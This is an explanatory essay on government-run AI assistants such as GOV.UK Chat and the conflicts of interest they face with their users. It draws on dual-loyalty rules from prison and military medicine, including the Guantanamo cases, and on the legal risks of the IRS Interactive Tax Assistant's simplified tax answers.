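# AI assistants that governments deploy to people under state power

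## What is a government AI assistant, and how does it work?

A government AI assistant is a chatbot, voice bot, translation tool or AI agent that a public body runs for the people it deals with. Britain, the United States, Ukraine and Singapore now have one for general questions about public services, and a few government assistants can also fetch documents or make payments. The state that runs the assistant can also refuse users' claims, fine them, detain them or order them out of the country, so its interests can conflict with theirs. Prison and military doctors face a similar conflict, called dual loyalty, between their duties to the patient and to the institution.

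*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), a post by the UK government's central digital team, Government Digital Service (GDS), announced the launch of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. In the comments, one reader asked whether an application for British citizenship needs a photograph of the applicant or of the referees. Another could not link an eVisa to an immigration account, and gave passport and visa application numbers that are blank in the published comment. If they had asked the chatbot instead, a wrong answer about the photograph could have delayed the application or caused it to fail. A wrong answer about the account could have left the second reader unable to show the eVisa, and people who can't show one may struggle to prove their right to be in the country.

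State power here means the legal capacity to take or withhold a person's money, lock them up or change their right to stay in the country, whether or not they agree. This makes a government assistant different from a shop's chatbot in three ways. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund can go to another shop, but a person applying to the Home Office has no alternative. Unlike a shop, the state can also force people to hand over documents. The UK tax authority, HMRC, has this power, and IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) describes draft changes that could extend it to AI-generated tax calculations. Finally, the state that answers a person's question also decides whether they may work, stay or keep their savings.

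The Government Digital Service, part of the UK's science and technology department, runs GOV.UK Chat, but the Home Office decides on citizenship. Someone who asks the chatbot about citizenship therefore gets the answer from one part of government and the decision from another. When a tax authority runs its own chatbot, the same body provides both.

### Four kinds of system

Some assistants only inform. GOV.UK Chat is one: it explains published guidance and can't touch anybody's file.

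Some government AI assistants carry out tasks for people. Ukraine's Diia.AI, the agent in the country's public-services app, can pay a traffic fine or produce a residence record on request.

Translation tools help a person and an official who don't share a language communicate through speech or text. For example, US Customs and Border Protection built an app called CBP Translate for its officers' conversations with travellers.

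Finally, some assistants are staff-facing tools, which officials use when dealing with people who never use the tools themselves and may not know they exist. In June 2026 the Ukrainian government allowed AI to take over part of the work of administrators in its walk-in service centres, according to Daily News' *ШІ допомагатиме адміністраторам ЦНАПів надавати послуги та підвищувати рівень знань* (2026).

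The type of assistant matters mostly because it affects who can catch a mistake. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about childcare can compare it with the official page, but someone who asks an agent to pay a fine finds out about a mistake only after the agent has acted. A traveller who speaks no English can't check whether a tool has translated their words correctly for an officer. When staff use an assistant to handle a person's case, that person sees no output to check.

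### GOV.UK Chat, step by step

GOV.UK Chat is a good system to examine in detail because the Government Digital Service (GDS) has published so much about it. The fullest account is the official transparency record, GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which covers the version GDS tested in October 2025. Later posts add some engineering details.

1. **Sign-in.** The person opens the GOV.UK app, signs in with One Login, the government's shared account, and opts in to the chatbot. Three screens then explain its scope, remind the person that AI makes mistakes, and ask for consent to the use of conversation data, as Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes. A code tied to the login groups the person's questions into one history.

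2. **Question and filter.** The person types a question. Before any AI model sees it, ordinary software searches the text for common patterns of personal data: an @ sign in the middle of an unbroken string suggests an email address, and sixteen digits in a row suggest a bank card. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the person why. This works for data with a fixed shape. A sentence like "I have overstayed my visa by two months" has none, and would pass.

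3. **Routing.** A language model sorts the question by what the person seems to want (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that guidance can answer) and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. An ambiguous question gets a clarifying question back. A guardrail, meaning an automatic check, blocks inappropriate requests at this point.

4. **Retrieval.** GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. GDS first removes the kinds of document likely to contain personal data or unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000, and cuts those at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. A second model, Amazon's Titan, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The question gets the same treatment, and the system looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest. It then reorders the results so that current and authoritative kinds of page come first.

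5. **Answer.** The question and the retrieved chunks go to Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. With them go standing instructions from GDS, the system prompt, which users normally do not see. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), these tell the model to rely only on the guidance supplied, to write in GOV.UK style and to cite the pages it uses. Where the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

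6. **Check and links.** Another pass through a language model screens the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. If the draft passes, the person sees it with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

7. **Logging.** GDS keeps the question, the answer and the details of the model's responses for twelve months.

The model has no access to the person's tax account or visa file. It works from general guidance and whatever the person typed, so it can explain a rule but can't look up whether the person meets it. GDS states in the transparency record that the tool doesn't make decisions or assist with them, and that it summarises guidance but doesn't give advice. This describes the software accurately, but the citizenship applicant will still choose which photograph to attach based on what the screen shows.

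### Who controls what

Anthropic trains Claude, the model that answers the questions. It does not receive the questions, because this copy of Claude runs in cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service (GDS) controls (GDS (2025), *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice*). Anthropic also gave GDS engineering support, and the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the company and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had helped the team put guardrails in place (Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Public Sector*).

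GDS controls nearly everything between the model and the person: the pages in the database, the system prompt, the filters and the logs. An organisation in this position is usually called the operator. An operator can even switch to a different developer's model. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the first versions ran on the technology behind ChatGPT before GDS moved to Claude.

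The user decides whether to opt in, what to type and whether to follow the links. Clearing the history deletes it from the phone, but a copy stays on the servers until the twelve-month retention period ends.

Other government departments have a less visible share of control because they write the guidance. An answer about citizenship, for example, draws on the Home Office's pages. GOV.UK Chat does not search outside sites, so it does not use a charity's guide to challenging a refusal.

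In AI, a principal is a party whose instructions or interests a system is supposed to serve. GDS is clearly a principal of GOV.UK Chat, because its instructions frame every answer, and the person asking presumably is too. Which of them comes first hardly matters for a question about free childcare, where both want the same correct answer, but it could matter a good deal for a question about how to contest a penalty.

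### How accurate are the answers?

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat and reported on them in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a test version of the app 2,670 questions over four weeks. Topics across the two pilots included tax, benefits and visas. Users made 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the guardrails stopped all of them.

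Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS measured this with a mix of subject experts and automated tools. Reviewers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand for the web pilot, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope for the app. In the automated tests, a language model estimates, among other things, how much of an answer is factually right and how many of the necessary facts it includes.

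Assessors mark an answer accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK sets for its published content. Many of the 10% that failed answered only part of the question, so the failures were not all fabrications. For someone under state power, an incomplete answer can still be a serious error if it leaves out a deadline or an exception that applies to them.

In another way the standard is lenient, because answers are checked against GOV.UK itself. An answer that repeats a page counts as correct even where the page simplifies the law or is out of date. The 90% is an average across all topics, and GDS doesn't break it down, so it's hard to know whether the assistant answers visa questions more or less accurately than questions about driving licences. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but doesn't give their scores.

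GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, then about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, so those percentages would represent 33 and 29 people. Volunteer testers probably aren't a random sample of users, but even if they were, the true share who find the chatbot useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. The average answer took 10.7 seconds, which users found acceptable, but their satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster replies.

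People with a real problem tend to ask several questions, so one accurate answer is often not enough. The app testers averaged about four questions each. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that five answers in a row are all right is 59% (0.9^5). At the old accuracy of 76%, it would have been 25%.

The errors are probably not independent, though. Someone who asks five questions about one unusual visa runs into the same gap in the guidance each time, while someone asking about car tax may never meet one. The errors then fall on fewer people. In the extreme case, overall accuracy is still 90%, but 90% of people get all five answers right, rather than 59%, and the other 10%, who have the hard cases, get all five wrong.

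However, accuracy may be lower than 90% in long conversations that change subject. GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages as context for each new answer, and according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), clearing old messages before changing the subject makes answers more accurate. GDS hasn't published accuracy by length of conversation, which would show whether longer conversations do worse.

GDS thought the results were good enough to go ahead. It switched the chatbot on in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The app had 563,000 registered users that month. Ministers hope the chatbot will reduce the load on government call centres. Trendall reports that some of these take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the department thinks the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries.

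### Elsewhere

Ukraine launched its mobile agent on the same day as the British chatbot. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) gives the ministry's count of users and lists the agent's initial functions, which were producing residence records for adults and children and paying traffic fines. The list did not include contesting a fine. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, describes a newer function in his column for 24 Канал, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026). When a user asks for their credit history, the agent checks whether a free report is due, sends the user's verified tax number to the credit bureau and puts the finished document in the chat. Kyslyi writes that the system masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud language model.

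The White House opened America.gov on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that a White House design team built the site, that the General Services Administration, a federal agency, operates it, and that it uses the models Grok and Gemini. People can use it without an account. The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and accepts speech and PDF files, but for now it only provides information, as Oberoi (2026) notes in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. The government plans to add forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, according to the site. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

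Other governments have moved more carefully. Singapore began testing a chatbot in August 2026 and said that it does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Estonia built its chatbots without large language models. The chatbots pick out key words and infer what the user wants, so their conversation is stiffer, but they are less likely to mislead, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*.

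GDS is leaning towards the Ukrainian model. It is experimenting with ways for GOV.UK Chat to carry out tasks and to pass users to a department's own AI agent. GOV.UK Chat could then connect the citizenship applicant, within the same chat, to the agent of the department that decides the application.

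## What did prison and military medicine learn about serving both a patient and the state?

A chatbot run by the same department that decides its users' cases is in much the same position as a doctor employed by a prison. The doctor is there to help the prisoner, but the prison can put that prisoner in solitary confinement and may want a medical signature first. Doctors and nurses have long worked under this arrangement, and they have often broken the rules they wrote for it.

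The most detailed rules are in *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice*, which the American organisation Physicians for Human Rights published with the University of Cape Town in 2002. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had documented how health professionals kept silent about torture under apartheid, and had asked for standards. Its working group defined dual loyalty as a conflict between a clinician's professional duties to a patient and obligations to a third party, such as an employer, an insurer or the state. These obligations can be "express or implied, real or perceived".

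Guards can influence a doctor's decision without giving an order. *Dual Loyalties* (Fujio, 2011), a report on US immigration detention, gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to send a detainee to a segregation cell. A guard might order it, or might keep remarking that segregation makes the place safer. Or the guards might say nothing, and the doctor might still believe they want it. Any of these could change the doctor's decision. Likewise, a chatbot could favour an agency even if its system prompt doesn't tell it to, for example because the agency wrote all the pages it draws on.

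### When may the state come first?

The working group accepted some limits on a doctor's loyalty to the patient. A doctor who examines someone for a disability benefit may report what they find, even if the person loses the benefit as a result. Doctors may also break confidentiality to stop an epidemic or protect someone from harm.

The group set three conditions for such departures. First, a body that knows medical ethics and is free of undue state influence must already have recognised the exception. Second, the clinician must tell the patient about the departure and the reasons for it. Third, the departure must not violate the patient's human rights. If it would, the patient comes first, even if a law says otherwise. Clinicians are not supposed to weigh the state's interests against the patient's rights themselves, and they stay loyal to the patient unless a recognised exception applies.

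In medical ethics, clinicians usually balance four principles: respect for the patient's choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. The four have no set ranking, so two doctors can reach opposite answers in the same case, and a doctor under pressure can find a balance that suits the employer. The human rights test is meant to rule out some options before the balancing starts.

The group illustrated the difference with a case from 1997. The provincial health department asked a Cape Town teaching hospital to refuse treatment to illegal immigrants and report them to the Department of Home Affairs. The hospital's ethics committee decided that clinicians should not do this, so the hospital gave the task to clerks. The doctors no longer had to take part, but the immigrants were no better off. Under the human rights test, the policy is wrong whoever carries it out. The same would apply to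 an agency that stopped its chatbot from reporting users but had another system read the logs.

The test works best for torture, which human rights law forbids without exception. It's less decisive when two rights conflict, and the group conceded that rights sometimes need balancing too.

### The rules for prisons and armies

In prisons, the guidelines give clinicians independence in their medical and ethical judgments and keep them out of security work:

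- They take no part in punishment, which includes certifying that a prisoner is fit for solitary confinement, shackles or caning.
- They see patients out of officers' earshot, and disclose only what they must to protect other people's health.
- They report torture and ill-treatment to the prison authorities and, where appropriate, to an independent medical authority, after weighing the risk of reprisals against the prisoner.

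A clinician may not approve a punishment, but may still treat someone in solitary and press for their removal on medical grounds.

The Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, revised in 2015, bar health staff from any role in imposing disciplinary sanctions. But health staff must visit prisoners in involuntary separation every day, and can recommend changes to the separation. Non-medical staff may not overrule clinical decisions, and health staff may breach confidentiality only when there is a real and imminent threat to the patient or others.

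The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, bars doctors in its Declaration of Tokyo from facilitating torture and even from being present when someone uses or threatens it, as Rubenstein (2007) notes in *First, Do No Harm*. The medical bodies disagreed about body searches. The WMA held that doctors should take part in searches of body cavities because they have the skill to avoid injuring the prisoner. The British Medical Association objected that doctors would then be using force, and would allow it only with true informed consent. The 2002 group was stricter, requiring that the prisoner ask for the doctor and understand that the doctor is acting as an examiner.

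The guidelines also cover doctors who examine people for a court or an agency. These evaluators must explain the purpose of the examination, say that it isn't confidential from whoever ordered it, and leave irrelevant medical details out of the report. Estelle v. Smith (1981), a US Supreme Court case, dealt with a related problem, a psychiatrist's pre-trial examination of a defendant. For asylum seekers, the group wanted one doctor to treat the person and another to evaluate them. This is role separation, the rule that whoever helps a person does not also judge, police or report on that person. The group admitted that this separation was rare in practice, partly because few doctors have the necessary expertise.

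Under the guidelines, military clinicians are health professionals first and officers second. Civilian ethics apply to them, with exceptions only for "absolutely essential military purposes", and a committee that includes civilians should review those exceptions. As a practical compromise on confidentiality, a doctor may tell a commander that a soldier is unfit for duty, for how long and with what restrictions, but not share the detailed medical information behind that judgment. A government assistant could follow a similar rule by passing on only the information needed for a decision, not the conversation in which it came up.

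### Guantanamo

The American military broke many of these rules at Guantanamo Bay. Rubenstein, then the head of Physicians for Human Rights, uses a log that *Time* magazine obtained to describe the interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani. Interrogators kept him in isolation for 160 days and questioned him for 18 to 20 hours a day, for at least 48 days in a row. When his heartbeat became very slow, doctors sent him to hospital, ordered an electrocardiogram and a CT scan, and eventually let him sleep. The treatment may have saved his life, but it also allowed the abuse to continue, because the interrogation resumed after the doctors cleared him.

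The military later made this mixture of roles official. It set up behavioural science teams, which included psychologists, to advise interrogators on detainees' vulnerabilities. The teams were also supposed to act as safety officers. Rubenstein argues that such safeguards never work, because medical approval soon becomes routine and interrogators take it as permission to go ahead. A Defense Department review, by contrast, found that the techniques used on al-Qahtani broke no prohibition on torture or inhuman treatment.

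A 2005 Army survey gives some idea of how common medical involvement was beyond al-Qahtani's case. In Afghanistan, 17% of the health personnel who responded said they had been present during an interrogation, as did 10% in Iraq. It's unclear what they did during the interrogations.

Force-feeding is a harder case, because the clinician who does it may be keeping the patient alive. In the summer of 2014, a Navy nurse at Guantanamo refused to feed hunger strikers through tubes in their noses. Military Times (2016) reported that hundreds of doctors, nurses and medics had taken part over the years, and that officials said he was the only one to refuse. The Navy sent him home. His commander decided against a court martial but recommended that he have to justify staying in the Navy, according to JURIST's *No court martial for nurse who refused Guantanamo force-feeding* (2014).

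The nurse had served for 18 years, and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Quiet Hero of Guantánamo* notes that a discharge could have cost him his retirement and veterans' benefits. Associated Press' *No penalty for Guantanamo nurse who refused to force-feed* reports that the head of Navy personnel rejected the commander's recommendation in May 2015. But his lawyer told Military Times (2015) that the charge sheet and the nurse's rebuttal would stay in his service record. The nurse was back on duty by May 2016, almost two years after he refused.

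The military argued in its defence that it kept prisoners alive by humane methods. A federal judge faced the same dilemma in the case of a prisoner named Dhiab. The judge said that the way the military fed Dhiab caused "unnecessary suffering" and temporarily banned it, but then lifted the ban to protect him from starvation, according to a news story on the UC Davis website.

The medical associations focused on consent. Under the Declaration of Tokyo, doctors may not artificially feed a prisoner who understands the consequences of refusing food, and a second, independent doctor should confirm this understanding. I think the case for this rule is stronger in a prison than elsewhere, because the prison has its own reasons to avoid a death in custody and so is badly placed to decide that a prisoner's refusal doesn't count.

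It's unclear why the nurse was the only one to refuse. Perhaps nearly everyone else thought the feeding was right, or perhaps refusing was too risky for them. He had powerful support from outside the Navy. The American Nurses Association wrote to the Defense Secretary on his behalf (PRI, 2015), and Physicians for Human Rights and the American Medical Association campaigned for him. A government chatbot has no professional association to defend it, and the agency that runs it can rewrite its instructions.

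### Immigration detention

Clinicians at Guantanamo were asked to do things to detainees, but in US immigration detention the more common complaint was that detainees did not get care. Fujio's report describes the system in 2011, when it held about 33,000 people a night in some 250 facilities. The federal detention health service belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which also ran deportations. In its mission statement, the service promised health care "in support of immigration law enforcement".

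Fujio describes the case of Francisco Castaneda, a detainee from El Salvador with a painful, bleeding lesion on his penis. The medical staff who examined him saw that he needed an immediate biopsy, but health service officials refused it as elective. They approved it eleven months later. A couple of days before the appointment, the immigration agency released him, which meant it no longer had to pay. He had cancer, and he died a year later.

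The staff who examined Castaneda were loyal to him, but they didn't control the decision. A government assistant could fail someone in the same way, by correctly telling them to apply for something that another office then refuses.

Fujio recommends that detention clinicians report to a health body, such as the Department of Health and Human Services, rather than to Homeland Security or a private contractor. But Castaneda's detention began in March 2006, and officials were already refusing the biopsy while the health service was formally part of Health and Human Services, which it remained until 2007. The recommendation may still be right, but this suggests that the parent department matters less than who pays for treatment and who can deny it.

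Segregation created another conflict. Some facilities put people with mental illness in solitary cells because staff could not manage them. Detainees who asked for mental health care sometimes ended up there too, which gave others a good reason to keep quiet about their symptoms. It was also hard to complain, because detainees had to bring grievances to staff in their own facility first. When government auditors tested the inspector general's complaint hotline at 23 facilities, they found it blocked or restricted at 12.

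Fujio's report is advocacy, and it collects bad cases without estimating how common they were. Fujio cites 113 deaths in custody between October 2003 and October 2010 and calls the death rate high. With 20,000 to 33,000 people detained at a time, that is about 0.6 deaths per thousand detainees a year, which is lower than the rate for Americans in their thirties. But the count leaves out people like Castaneda, who died after release. The individual cases are better evidence of bad care than the total is.

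Besides the change of employer, the report recommends more staff, clear lines of accountability, an independent monitor, an ombudsman, legally enforceable standards, and rules designed for temporary custody instead of punishment.

### What does the wider research show?

For *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings*, Suh, Robinson and Kaplan (2025) searched three databases for studies published up to February 2024. They found 639 and kept 63, which covered prisons, military detention, combat zones, immigration detention and psychiatric units. Two reviewers coded each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

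One classification lists five kinds of loyalty that can compete with a clinician's loyalty to the patient: loyalty to institutions, to laws and regulations, to the clinician's own ethical and professional commitments, to society, and to other individuals. Only some of these involve orders from an employer. Without being ordered to, a doctor might withhold a painkiller because of worries about misuse, or favour a wounded comrade over an enemy.

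The harms also fell into five groups:

- delaying or withholding care
- treating people against their will, mainly by force-feeding
- breaching confidentiality, for example for deportation proceedings
- taking part in cruel or unnecessary procedures
- falsifying records or leaving things out of them

The review can't show how often any of this happens, because it included only papers that discussed dual loyalty. Some of the 63 papers made ethical arguments without new data, and in some cases the reviewers inferred the conflict themselves.

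The proposed remedies were human rights training, openness with patients about conflicting duties, and institutional changes such as independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers. There is little evidence about which of these work, although Suh and colleagues cite research on patients in court-ordered therapy to support the claim that openness strengthens trust. That is encouraging, since a warning about divided loyalties could be expected to weaken trust.

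### Does it help to take clinicians out of the prison's chain of command?

The 2002 group wanted prison doctors to answer to someone other than prison administrators and to be paid from another source. It also suggested rotating clinicians out of prisons so they wouldn't come to identify with the institution.

Norway moved prison health care into the ordinary public health system in 1988, France did so in 1994, and England completed its transfer to the National Health Service in 2006. Fujio describes a Swiss model in which prison clinicians work for university hospitals and rotate in and out, and reports that health professionals there considered this separation from the prison administration central to good care.

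Their opinion has some value, but it doesn't measure prisoners' health. National transfers are also hard to evaluate because no country assigned prisons to health ministries at random, and a before-and-after comparison would also pick up changes in funding, treatments and the prison population. I think the case for separation rests mainly on the argument about incentives, which is a good one, and much less on proof that prisoners became healthier.

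New York City offers a rare inside view of a separated service, in which the health department ran medical care in the jails and a different department ran security. In *Data-Driven Human Rights* (2015), Glowa-Kollisch, Graves and colleagues, all from the health service, looked for dual loyalty and found a lot of it.

The researchers first read 5,604 notes on 24 patients in solitary confinement. In 651 of them, about 12%, the writer seemed to serve security rather than the patient. The most common sign was a remark that the patient was "goal directed", meaning they were hurting themselves or threatening to in order to get out of solitary. In focus groups with 24 mental health workers, more than a third said their work regularly compromised their ethics. In interviews, 19 patients who had harmed themselves expressed a shared belief that mental health staff were part of the security system,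 with one saying, "The doctor is not for us."

The service then wrote an online training course with six scenarios, and more than 600 of its 1,400 staff took it. Some results:

| Scenario | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient says officers caused an injury that they blame on a fight | 93% had met or heard of something similar |
| A patient asks for a condom | 27% would report the patient to security for having sex |
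| Officers beat a restrained patient in the clinic | 16% had met or heard of something similar |

The course was voluntary, so these figures may not represent all staff. The health service's own policy allowed condoms, so the staff who would have reported the patient were doing the security staff's job without being told to. Others feared retaliation, including one who worried that officers would take "extra-long" to respond if a patient attacked medical staff.

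We don't know whether separation improved care in New York, because there was no comparison with a jail where the security department also ran health care, and no data from before the separation. Separation didn't remove the conflict, because clinicians still relied on the officers for their safety. But a health service that answered to the jail's managers would probably have found it harder to publish these results, so separation may have helped in that way.

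Similar problems occur in ordinary American hospitals, whose staff don't work for a prison. In one survey that Suh and colleagues cite, nearly half of staff did not ask officers to leave the room while they took a prisoner's history or did an exam, and 42% shared care plans with officers without a clear reason. Many hospital staff don't know the rules, and they defer to the person in uniform.

GOV.UK Chat is already separate from the Home Office in this way, though it still relies on the Home Office's guidance about citizenship.

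### The case for mixed roles

Sometimes a clinician should serve the state. If every doctor who reported on a disability claim acted as the claimant's advocate, agencies would discount all the reports, and people with honest claims would suffer. The 2002 group accepted this argument for evaluators, as long as they disclose their role and reach their findings independently. It also accepted that a prison doctor may have to break confidentiality to stop one prisoner from abusing another.

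The military argument is more contested. Army doctors may treat the lightly wounded first so that they can return to battle, while more serious cases wait. A commander could argue that losing the battle would kill more people, including the wounded. The working group called the practice unacceptable, although it allowed exceptions to civilian ethics in other cases for essential military purposes. It also noted that volunteers may have waived some of their rights as patients by enlisting, but doubted that conscripts had.

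In New York, medical clearance for solitary confinement grew out of concern for mentally ill prisoners and the hope that clinicians would keep the most vulnerable out. Over about a decade, it became part of the punishment process. Glowa-Kollisch and colleagues concluded that clearance had no scientific support and damaged patients' trust, and the health service planned to end its role in clearance.

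If clinicians withdraw from screening people for solitary confinement, the jail may punish people whom a clinician would have kept out. To avoid this, the Mandela Rules let clinicians object to a placement but never approve one. That is probably the best compromise, but officers could still treat a doctor's silence as permission. Mental health staff in New York already felt that their rounds in solitary served mainly to confirm that patients could stay there.

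Disclosing one's role is the easiest of these safeguards to copy, since a chatbot can state which agency runs it and who will read the conversation. Disclosure helps less when the person can't refuse. A patient with a choice of doctors can go elsewhere after such a warning, but a prisoner usually can't, and someone who skips the medical examination for a disability benefit may lose the benefit.

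## What happens when a tax authority's chatbot explains the law to the person who owes?

A tax authority both explains the law and collects the tax, so a mistake in its explanation can cost the taxpayer money. The best-studied example is the Interactive Tax Assistant, a web tool run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority. It asks fixed questions, and each reply leads to another question until it reaches a result, such as "deductible" or "taxable". It doesn't use generative AI.

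The IRS built the software in 2008 for its helpline staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers. It opened a version to the public in 2010, which covered 55 topics by January 2021. The public tool gets more than 2.5 million visits in a normal year.

### Simplexity

In *Automated Agencies* (2023), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call the main weakness of such tools "simplexity." Simplexity occurs when an agency presents the law as clear and simple without pointing out the complications or removing them. Lawmakers achieve simplicity, by contrast, when they remove complicated provisions from the law.

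For example, the tool lists artificial teeth as a deductible medical expense, without conditions. The statute doesn't allow a deduction for cosmetic work unless it corrects a deformity caused by a birth defect, an injury or a disease. An aspiring model who buys new teeth to look better would get the wrong answer from the tool.

In ten interviews, officials told Blank and Osofsky that agencies simplify the law because users want very short answers. One said that people "don't read and they don't want a lot of content". A full explanation that nobody finishes may be worse than a short one that is right for most people. The tool works well on easy questions. In April 2020, for example, it correctly told taxpayers that the pandemic had moved the filing deadline to 15 July.

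Blank and Osofsky worried more that officials didn't seem to see the trade-off. One official said none of the content "could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had vetted all of it. Some also thought people didn't really rely on the tools, although the agencies promoted them and counted heavy use as a success.

### A generous answer and a harsh one

Blank and Osofsky's main example is a car salesman who wants to become a manager and is considering an MBA. He asks the tool whether he could deduct the cost.

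1. He picks the topic on work-related education.
2. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. Managers at his dealership don't officially need an MBA, so he answers no.
3. He answers a few more questions.
4. The tool tells him that the expenses are deductible.

The law is much less certain. The IRS has often challenged MBA deductions in court. It lost cases in 1977 and 2005 and won others in 1983 and 1988. The outcome can depend on circumstances that the tool's questions don't cover, such as why the person took the degree.

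*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025), a reply to Blank and Osofsky's book, describes a later version of the example in which the tool does worse. A recent graduate has just started a job at a large company, and the tool again indicates that the MBA is deductible. Further down, it adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses under the 2017 tax law. This note overrides the answer above it, and would also defeat the car salesman's claim if he is an employee.

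The tool can also overstate what a person owes. A swimmer wins a university scholarship, and the offer letter requires her to stay eligible for swim meets and perhaps to help with fundraising. Her parents ask the tool whether the scholarship is taxable. It asks what portion was payment for services she had to perform, they choose "All", and it tells them to count the money as income. But the tool never asks whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she couldn't compete. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university won't cancel it for that reason.

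The harsh answer could be right, but the tool doesn't collect enough information to determine whether it is. The letter also requires the swimmer to meet health and fitness standards, so the university might be able to cancel the scholarship after an injury.

In both cases the user honestly answers a question that sounds ordinary but has a technical meaning. Cauble points out that phrases like "trade or business" and "payment for services" rest on case law that most users have never heard of. The IRS could then say that the tool was correct and the user gave it the wrong input, but the tool left the difficult part of the legal analysis to someone without legal training.

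### Why the two errors are unequal

Suppose the salesman deducts $20,000 and pays tax at 22%. He saves $4,400. If the IRS audits him and rejects the deduction, he must pay the $4,400 with interest, and a 20% penalty would add $880.

A taxpayer who relies on a generous answer probably won't be audited. *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble 2026) cites figures showing that the IRS audited 1% of 2017 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. Most such taxpayers therefore keep the money, and the treasury bears the loss. Cauble also cites a study estimating that Black taxpayers are audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

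If the chatbot's answer is wrongly harsh and the swimmer's family follows it, they pay more tax than they owe. As Blank and Osofsky note, the government will typically not challenge someone for claiming too little, so the family may never find out. Audits catch some errors in the taxpayer's favor, but there is no comparable routine for finding errors against the taxpayer.

People with good advisers can avoid both errors. They can also pay for a letter ruling, in which the IRS applies the law to a transaction the taxpayer has described in full. The taxpayer can generally rely on that ruling.

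### Can the taxpayer rely on the answer?

In the United States, a wrong answer from the chatbot doesn't change the tax due. Courts have held for decades that only statutes, regulations and judicial decisions can determine the tax, and that an inaccurate IRS publication doesn't help the taxpayer.

A taxpayer can defend against a negligence penalty by showing a "reasonable basis" for the claim, but that basis must come from a fixed list of authorities that doesn't include the tool. A broader defence covers taxpayers who acted in good faith and with reasonable cause. Relying on the tool may support this defence, but doesn't guarantee it. In a 2004 case, a lawyer said he had relied on a tax form's instructions, but he lost, partly because the court thought he should have sought professional advice.

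Taxpayers misled by the tool may also be unable to get the relief available for other wrong advice from the IRS. A statute gives some relief for erroneous written advice, but the tool carries a disclaimer that its answers aren't "written advice". The IRS's internal manual allows relief for wrong oral advice, but that doesn't obviously cover text on a screen.

Someone who overpaid because of the tool gets no extra time to correct their return, so they may learn of the mistake too late to claim the money back.

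British taxpayers have somewhat more protection. In its guidance to staff, HMRC gives as an example of reasonable care a person who gave it all the facts and followed its advice, and reasonable care rules out a penalty. Under a long-standing concession, HMRC also repays tax after the usual deadline if an official error caused the overpayment and nobody disputes the facts. It's unclear whether a misleading chatbot answer would count as an official error.

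British courts can sometimes hold HMRC to a statement that was too generous, if it was clear and unqualified, but such claims are hard to win. In the Gaines-Cooper case in 2011, the Supreme Court accepted that an HMRC booklet on tax residence could bind HMRC, but decided that it didn't contain the promise the taxpayers claimed. GOV.UK Chat's reminder to check its answers might qualify them enough to defeat a similar claim.

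### Do people expect to be protected?

Many Americans think the IRS would protect them. In Cauble's survey, 2,191 US adults who passed attention checks read about a taxpayer with one of four problems. Some were shown an extract from an IRS publication, some screenshots of the Interactive Tax Assistant, and others an invented helpline conversation.

Depending on the group, 29% to 95% of people interpreted the guidance in a way that was or might be wrong. Of these people, 53% to 75% were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were probably right, so people's confidence was almost no guide to whether they had understood the law.

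In the two scenarios where the guidance was too generous, 41% and 48% predicted that the taxpayer would escape penalties. In the two where it was too harsh, 56% and 52% thought the taxpayer would get more time to amend the return.

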